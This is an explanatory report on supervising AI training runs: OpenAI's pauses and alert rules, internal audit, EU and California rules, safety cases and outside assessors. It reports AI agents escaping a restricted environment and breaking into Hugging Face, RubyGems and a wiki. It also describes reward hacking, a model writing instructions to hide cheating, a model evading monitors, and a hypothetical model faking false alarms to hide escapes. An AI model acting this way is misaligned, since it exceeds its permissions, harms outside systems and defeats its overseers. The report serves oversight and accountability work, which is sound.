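OpenAI's decisions after the Hugging Face break-in were much more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned frontier run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

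OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, was another reason for caution. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

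It is debatable whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt development. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, but some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But it never set out that standard, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI could therefore argue that its new controls were the missing standard. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the standard after it needed one and decided for itself that it had met the standard.

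A stricter reading of the rule would have required a complete halt, which would also have stopped the safety and alignment work that OpenAI prioritized when it moved jobs to the more secure systems. Because OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, not confirmed it, a partial halt was arguably reasonable.

OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee. Outsiders can't tell whether the group asked for a longer pause, whether leadership followed its advice, or who had to approve each restart. The same is true of the 11-day pause in September, which followed a much faster response. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer, and a new version could answer these questions for future pauses.

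### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI also changed how staff must respond to alerts. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have a separate 30-minute limit to conclusively determine that the alert is a false positive, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

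The second limit is the more important change. In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause it even if they were only unsure. Staff are often unsure when a model does something new, so the rule should lead to many more pauses, as long as the monitoring system gives the alerts its highest priority. It is unclear whether the 27 June alert would have received that priority.

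Under the rule, the research team, which usually wants its run to finish, helps decide whether the alert is false, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. If most alerts are false, staff may also become too quick to dismiss them. A developer could check for this by having someone outside those teams review a sample of the dismissed alerts each month.

OpenAI has tested the new system on the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have had more than a day left. But the replay tested only the software, and a lack of time was not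 the problem in June.

The September incident is better evidence, because real staff had to respond. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and came two months after an incident that had made everyone at the company more alert. A staged incident during a quiet period would be a fairer test.

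OpenAI now requires this level of monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models covered. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership is responsible for funding safeguards, so someone would also have to be accountable for a future decision to spend less on monitoring.

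In October, the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Developers should also write shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and check that their controls work before restarting any agents. The agencies drew on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Combined with OpenAI's rule, this would let on-call staff stop a run but require an executive to restart it. That seems sensible, since an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

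### Who finds the errors, and who hears about them

Staff can answer for a mistake only if someone discovers it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face uncovered a fault in training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI disclosed the fault, but found it only because the break-in had forced it to investigate.

In September, OpenAI published criteria for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on individual cases, the earliest dating from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model in training produced instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide cheating, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how common such behaviour is.

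OpenAI's earlier record was worse. The Business Times notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. That may have been a defensible reading of its rules at the time, but the people who made the decision worked for OpenAI, and disclosure would have embarrassed the company.

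### What an internal audit unit could check

Internal audit is one way to separate the people who check decisions from those who make them. An internal audit unit examines a company's controls independently of the staff who run them and reports to the board. Banks and most large listed companies have one. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues examined how AI developers could set one up, including what it should cover, who should staff it, how often it should audit, and what it should be able to see.

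They distinguish between three levels of controls. The alert of 27 June shows roughly what auditors could examine at each one:

| Level | Controls | What auditors could have examined |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Whether anyone had tested the agents for attempts to get around restrictions |
| System | Monitors, restricted environments, access rights and shut-off mechanisms | Whether the agents could reach the internet, and which runs the monitors covered |
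| Governance | Rules for decisions, escalation and reports to the board | What the on-call staff had to do, whether they knew about the sightings in May, and who reviewed their decision |

An audit of only the model or only the security system could have missed the human problem. Internal auditors also have the most experience at the governance level, since tracing a decision through a company's records is much the same job at a bank as at an AI laboratory.

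A company can staff the unit with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can be present all year, but they depend on the company for their careers. Outsiders can deliver bad news more easily, but they need time to learn how training works, and every additional person with access to a model's weights is a security risk. A mixed team seems best for most companies. Professional standards for internal audit call for the board to approve appointing or removing the unit's head, so that an executive who dislikes a finding can't simply dismiss her.

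Annual audits are too slow for AI training. About six weeks passed between the first sightings and the peak of the attack. A quarterly audit would have had about a 46% chance of falling within that period (6 weeks out of 13), and an annual one about 12%. Auditors would also have had to pick the right cases. A random check of 10% of incidents would have had only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two warnings (1 − 0.9²). Reviewing every case in which an agent got past a restriction would have worked much better.

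Auditors would therefore need access to alert logs, training records and staff messages, because written policies describe only what people were supposed to do. They should also be able to question the on-call staff soon after an incident, before people settle on a shared account of what happened.

No leading AI laboratory appears to have described an internal audit unit that checks its safety decisions and reports to the board. The *Preparedness Framework* mentions internal audits, but only as part of OpenAI's security practices. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a general internal audit department but does not seem to have said whether it covers decisions about training models. Some laboratories may do such work without publicising it, but they would have little reason to keep it quiet, because disclosing that an audit unit exists is easy and reveals nothing about how a model works.

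An internal audit unit would still be part of the company. The board could ignore its reports, and the public would probably never see them. Its main benefit would be to give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Without such a unit, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may struggle to use its power to reverse decisions, because it has to rely heavily on management to learn which decisions deserve review.

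### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring internal audit. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under commitment 8, a company must assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** The board or another suitable independent body supervises how the company handles severe risks.
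- **Ownership.** Named executives manage those risks.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive helps to manage the risks and monitors the process, and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the supervising body whether the process is adequate, with support from an internal audit unit or an equivalent.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The requirement to separate monitoring from product development addresses the conflict of interest in OpenAI's chain of responsibility.

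OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the code, and that subsidiary's board oversees severe risks "for EU purposes". The document does not identify the executives who own the risks or the person who provides assurance, but it is only a public summary, and OpenAI may have named them in the full version. Even if it did, the subsidiary's directors may have little influence over a training run that executives in San Francisco control.

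OpenAI also promises to assess its governance framework at least every 12 months and to correct any failures to follow the EU code. But its legal department decides much of what the assessment considers, and OpenAI does not promise that anyone independent will carry it out. The framework mainly covers models the company has released. It applies to internal use "in some cases", when a model might get around the company's oversight. The framework may therefore only partly cover unreleased models under evaluation, like those involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

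### California's SB 53 and staff who report dangers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their internal governance practices. The state can penalise them if they don't follow it. They must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Act does not require internal audit or say who must be able to stop a training run. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading laboratory, and are paid by the company rather than by the executive who made the decision.

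Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Most categories require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk came about. Otherwise, a model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. What staff first saw in May would probably not have met this definition at the time.

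SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. The employees must have good reason to believe that the developer has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter.

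This gives staff a way to get past a manager who ignores them, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An on-call safety engineer would probably qualify. A rater employed by a data vendor would not, even if she was the first to notice that a model had learned something dangerous. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer with only an odd log entry and a suspicion could rarely claim to have evidence of that.

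OpenAI's own policy goes further in one respect, by letting any employee raise concerns about violations of the *Preparedness Framework*. The company promises to investigate reports and take corrective action on those it confirms. Neither this policy nor the law would have helped much in May or June 2026, because there is no sign that anyone was afraid to speak up. The team that noticed the message board seems not to have realised that someone else needed to know.

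### Outside grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on governance and other subjects. In the December 2025 edition, no company received an overall grade above C+. The panel relies largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a good governance grade mostly reflects sound policies and openness about them. OpenAI's published chain of decision looked the same on 26 June and 28 June, and would have given a panel no reason on either day to ask what the on-call staff were doing.

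## How does a developer argue in writing that training is adequately supervised?

A developer can write a safety case, which makes a claim about one activity and gives the reasoning and evidence for it. A safety case for a training run has to describe that run's model, safeguards and staff, and an outsider with access can check the description. A company's general safety policy doesn't show how well staff supervise a particular run. OpenAI now wants safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which present its argument about how much danger its existing models pose. In both approaches, the weakest part is the evidence about staff or from them.

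The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and military aviation also use them, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. AI researchers began to adapt the idea in 2024. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release, and counted training as part of development. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. A case about supervision relies mostly on controls, since its author only has to show that someone would notice and stop the model if it behaved badly.

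### The parts of a safety case

The developer starts with a top claim and states the setting in which it should hold. They divide this claim into sub-claims that someone can check, and support each one with evidence such as test results or logs. They then argue that the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. They also list their assumptions and any defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the argument even if all the evidence were accurate.

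A developer can easily present evidence for a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that does this when claiming that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A model's failure on 50 hacking tasks, for instance, would support that claim only if the tasks resembled what an attacker would try and the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. Readers can dispute these two assumptions only if the developer states them.

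Authors often diagram the whole structure. The most common style, Goal Structuring Notation, uses boxes and links them from the claims down through the argument to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues report that about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014. This shows that engineers find the notation usable, but not that it prevents accidents.

### A short case for one training run

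Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to train its coding model for another three weeks, in a restricted environment without internet access. Its top claim is that if the model tries to break out, staff will stop the run in time at least 90% of the time. "In time" means before the model reaches an outside system. The case has three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
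|---|---|---|
| Monitor: it raises an alert within 15 minutes for at least 96% of attempts | It missed 2 of 200 varied attempts that testers planted | Real attempts may be subtler than the planted ones |
| Procedure: the run pauses unless on-call staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the pause works at least 99% of the time | All 300 test stops worked | The model may be able to interfere with the stop |
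| People: on-call staff wrongly dismiss at most 5% of real alerts | Six engineers each judged ten real alerts mixed with false ones, and dismissed no real ones | The engineers may have been more alert than they would be at night |

The author first argues that staff should have time to act, because an alert and a decision take at most 45 minutes and the author assumes that the model would need at least two hours to reach an outside system. The author then multiplies the three rates to get the chance that staff succeed: 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 90%. The developer would need a much higher figure if an escape could do serious harm. To show that staff dismiss at most 1% of real alerts, the developer would need each of the six engineers to judge 50 real alerts without a mistake.

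*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) suggests a useful standard for claims about people. A checkable answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. In this case, the developer would have to name the six engineers and give the date of each test, not just write that "experienced staff are on call at all times."

Now suppose that nobody tested the engineers, and the author writes instead that all six are experienced and have taken a course on incidents. The evidence about the monitor and the procedure is as good as before, but the top claim no longer follows. If the engineers would dismiss a fifth of real alerts, staff would stop only 76% of attempts. More tests of the monitor would not fix the argument, because even if the monitor caught every attempt and every stop worked, staff would still stop only 80%. The developer would have to run the missing test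 or change the procedure, for example by pausing training after every alert until a second team has read the records.

The case can also fail after approval. If the engineer adds her exception to the AI grader's instructions a week into the run, the model may learn to put plausible excuses in the records that the monitor and the on-call staff read, which could make a real escape attempt look like a false alarm. So someone has to reopen the case when the reward changes.

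### What OpenAI wants before a run continues

In a proposal published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

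卜淑情 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, that the documentation should cover three technical safeguards: alignment training, containment and monitoring. In effect, the training team has to argue that the run won't teach the model to misbehave, that the model couldn't get out if it did, and that monitors would catch what it tried. The Indian Express reports that, under the proposal, developers should use versions of the model taken from the run to attack their own restricted environments and every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages. They should also track how often the model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress.

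Under the newer rules for staff, once the team has written its case, a colleague looks for holes in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent. The team has to respond to the dissent. Senior leaders then review the case. 卜淑情 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

If each of these three had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and they judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. They all read the same document and work for the same company, so the real benefit is probably smaller. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all. The dissent would be more convincing if its writer came from outside the training team and did not depend on the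 run's leaders for promotion.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews should take account of both. This gives them a personal reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor, so someone else should decide how serious it was.

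Several rules apply after approval. Bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. The company should have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. A run should also pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline. The automatic pause helps if an engineer is asleep, but not if the engineer reads the alert and misjudges it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. The company's separate 30-minute rule, which requires staff to show that the alert is false, deals better with misjudgement.

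The proposal does not appear to call for evidence that any of these people judge well. A developer could follow it by appointing a dissenter, three approvers and an on-call engineer without testing whether they can find a planted flaw or recognise a real alert. In the invented case, the evidence about the six engineers is therefore the easiest part to leave out while still following the guidelines.

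After a serious incident, developers should look for its cause by rerunning parts of the training with something removed or changed. Staff should be able to request the original records and samples of the model's output. Developers should tell affected outsiders quickly and publish their findings once the investigation ends. 凤凰网 also reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated or answers it scored. A faulty grader's errors survive in the models it helped to train, even after the developer switches the grader off.

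The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it does not seem to have published a completed one. Some outsiders will see more. thezvi reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will receive safety case documents. Apollo Research tests four claims about whether models could subvert their developer's safeguards.

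### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's review

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report assessed the danger from models that already existed, whereas in the documents OpenAI proposes, training teams would argue for permission to continue a run. In a section on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The concern is that a model that could do this might speed up dangerous work, including building its own successor, until people could no longer check the work.

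Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. In May 2026, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and its questions were coarse. If none of 15 surveyed employees believes that the model could replace a researcher, up to 18% of their colleagues could still believe it, at 95% confidence. A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish a model that saves an hour a week from one that does most of the job, because employees could answer "no" for both.

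Even a large and precise survey would measure what staff believe, and they may be wrong. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic relied on its employees' judgments without knowing how accurate they were.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and one answer can matter in a small survey. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, which probably made the error easier to find.

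METR's most important objection is that Anthropic concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that it could greatly accelerate AI research well before then. If a laboratory's researchers work three times as fast with a model's help, the people who check their work have three times as much to read, even though the model has not replaced any researchers. A better survey would not have fixed this, because Anthropic's argument left out a way that harm could occur.

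METR accepted that the risk was very low but maintained that Anthropic had not established this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but that other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. However, this later evidence cannot justify any decision Anthropic made in February, and the lack of public reports is fairly weak support because a company might keep such a success to itself.

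Anthropic seems to have responded by revising the report. METR wrote a second review that anticipated the revisions, and said it expected the public version to contain similar changes. It still recommended that readers use its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first presented it. METR had also advised Anthropic to survey more people, ask more detailed questions, and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Earlier warning is valuable because the February conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic has since built stronger ones.

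### The criticism from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI literature is about whether a finished model is safe to release. They point out that what makes an aircraft safe to fly, rather than the fact that it didn't crash in tests, is the careful decisions engineers made throughout its design.

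Developers would begin by identifying hazards, the possible sources of harm. They would try to eliminate each one, reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain, and log what they had done. A named "risk owner" would then accept the remaining risk or do more to reduce it. UK regulation uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer that applied this rule to itself would decide how much weight to give its own delays, so an outsider would need to check the calculation.

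Feakins and colleagues' criticism is most relevant to supervision where it concerns organisations. They object to an earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues, which implied that arguments about a company's safety culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a sound organisation matters more as a system becomes more capable and harder to understand. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, since it followed an alert that OpenAI's tools raised and its staff misjudged.

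David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches, reached a similar view. He quit, saying that the company's culture was "broken". He said that laboratories should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports and hire safety experts from such industries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker part is less likely to break, but developers often can't explain why a change in training improved a model's behaviour, so they have to test the result. AI safety cases will therefore depend more on tests than Feakins and colleagues would like. They accept that many quantitative methods from their field may not transfer, and that AI lacks the industry standards that engineers elsewhere use to set safety requirements. Their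 example is a diagram of a safety case about weapons-related abilities and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. It cites published research instead of records from a real system, so it shows how to organise an argument, but not that a developer could gather convincing evidence for it.

OpenAI's proposal addresses part of the criticism by requiring developers to make an argument during training and revisit it when circumstances change, but it leaves the use of the model to other reviews. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a case by stage because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. In the invented example, the exception in the grader's instructions could produce a model that makes dishonest excuses to customers a year later, and a release team that never saw the training case would not know to look for them.

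### Does writing a case encourage people to look for confirmation?

Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the activity to go ahead. Someone defending the claim that a run is safe will notice supporting evidence more easily and may stop looking once they have enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues think he has described a familiar failure that their field calls "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company has already decided.

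People have died because a system was safe only on paper. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every result in the case is true. Suppose an inadequate monitor has a 10% chance of passing any single test by luck. A team that tests it ten times, with small adjustments that make no real difference, has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The author could guard against this by recording the pass mark before the tests and listing every result.

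The best reply to Greenblatt is that a written case gives critics something specific to attack. METR could identify the survey, the miscounted answer and the missing route to harm because Anthropic had made a specific argument. If Anthropic had said only that its experts considered the risk very low, METR would have had much less to test. Collecting evidence doesn't remove confirmation bias either, since someone still has to decide what the evidence means and may not write down why.

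This reply works only if the critic has access, time and some power over the outcome. METR had access, but its review appeared about three months after the report. OpenAI's dissent comes before approval, which is better, but a dissenter with two days to examine a month's work would find little. A developer could test how useful its dissents are by occasionally planting a serious flaw in a case and recording how often the dissenter catches it.

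A reviewer will also find it easier to attack what the author wrote than to notice what is missing. thezvi praises OpenAI's proposal but worries that it relies on lists of risks, and doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. An author writing a case for OpenAI's evaluation in June 2026 would probably not have thought of agents coordinating on an improvised message board, unless they had heard about it from the team that saw it happen in May.

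## What can outside auditors establish, and who vouches for them?

Outside auditors can check only what they have access to and report only what their contracts allow. By early December 2026, they were starting to examine how particular models behaved during training, but they had few ways to examine the people who supervised that training. The auditors' own credibility rested mostly on their reputation.

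### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which show that each company has a management system for AI. The December 2023 standard requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifying firm reads the company's documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

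The standard does require a company to decide what competence its staff need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep records as proof. But the company sets the criterion. It could decide that anyone who approves changes to an AI grader needs a computer science degree and a half-day course, and the certifier would look for the degree and the course record. In the invented example, the certifier would probably accept these records, along with a rule that a second person must approve every change and a dated approval from the colleague who had read only a summary.

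National accreditation bodies assess and vouch for certifying firms, and a 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those firms' AI auditors must know. Auditors who examine training itself try to answer much harder questions, but no comparable system exists for them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table sets out the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Their cost estimates are very rough.

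| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything concealed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
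| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

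For questions about training supervisors, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor reads an organisation chart, interviews a few people and takes most of their answers at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reads escalation logs and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 could have come across the alert of 27 June and asked why the evaluation had continued. She would probably have needed AAL-3 to read what colleagues wrote to each other about it.

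A high assurance level means the auditor is confident in her conclusion, whether or not it favors the company. She could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

An auditor can also be right about what she examined but wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines a well-controlled public product but misses a riskier internal model. In "configuration drift", the system's settings change after she examines it. For example, once the engineer added the exception to the grader's instructions, an audit completed the week before would no longer describe the grader in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

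Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for that review. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. The agreements that followed in the autumn include some of the access they had in mind for AAL-2, but usually for a much narrower question.

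### How access, data and computing power trade off

Companies and auditors mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also measured how much an auditor gains from more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how far into the model each probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If a probe with less access but more queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can make up for limited access by making more queries.

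The answer depended on the task:

| Task | What the probe had to find out | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | More queries and a larger probe |
| Manipulation | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | Access to the model's internals, especially the early layers |
| Lying | Whether a language model's reply was a lie | Some access to the internals, with modest gains from queries and probe size |

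An auditor can measure fairness more precisely by making more queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model approves men more often than women, and both rates are near 50%. With 100 queries, half for each group, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, it falls to about one point. More queries don't help much against manipulation, though, if the developer may have swapped the answers.

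When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, deeper access sometimes failed to improve the results, but more computing power still did. Probes with deeper access may learn patterns that fit only the lies they were trained on, though this explanation is a guess.

Negotiators can use these results to work out what access auditors need. An outsider who wants to know how often an AI grader accepts bad excuses could learn a lot from 30,000 queries without seeing inside it. But if she suspects that the company has given her a more careful grader than the one it uses in training, she needs a different kind of access. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they test matches the one in use.

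The experiments are still far from an audit of a laboratory. Goyal and colleagues used well over a thousand small classifiers that they had trained themselves for the fairness and manipulation tasks, and used large language models, four in total, only for lie detection. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. The study did not measure what an auditor gains from documents, logs or interviews. Goyal and colleagues note that their method could include documents and logs, but running more queries cannot replace a conversation with an on-call engineer.

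### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR the broadest access of any outside evaluator whose terms are public. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

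METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. An auditor of training supervisors could do without customer data and probably without the architecture. Legal privilege is a bigger problem because a company's lawyers often direct the investigation after a serious incident, which can make its records privileged. METR could then be unable to read the documents that show who decided what. To avoid this, a company could agree in advance to keep logs, alerts and decision records open to the evaluators, regardless of who else is using them.

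METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards.

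Reports from the lowest tier warrant caution, even if the evaluator is excellent. If a company could block every unfavourable report, all the published ones would be favourable, whatever the blocked ones had found. A simple remedy would be to announce each review when it begins, so that outsiders notice if no report appears.

Anthropic did not offer METR these terms at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

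### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a separate task, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come mainly from the passages that thezvi quotes and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developer's controls, with six people over four months | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
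| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | One run; a broader assessment of monitors is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, over six weeks from early December | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training to find and fix faults | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

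Apollo's four claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model can plan without leaving traces, staff could miss its attempts and honestly report that there were none. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

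Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. It should be able to investigate much of what the first report covers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team will receive relevant code and data, along with training run results that include the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models. In the invented example, an assessor could find the engineer's exception, collect answers in which the model altered a test, and see whether excuses became more common as training went on.

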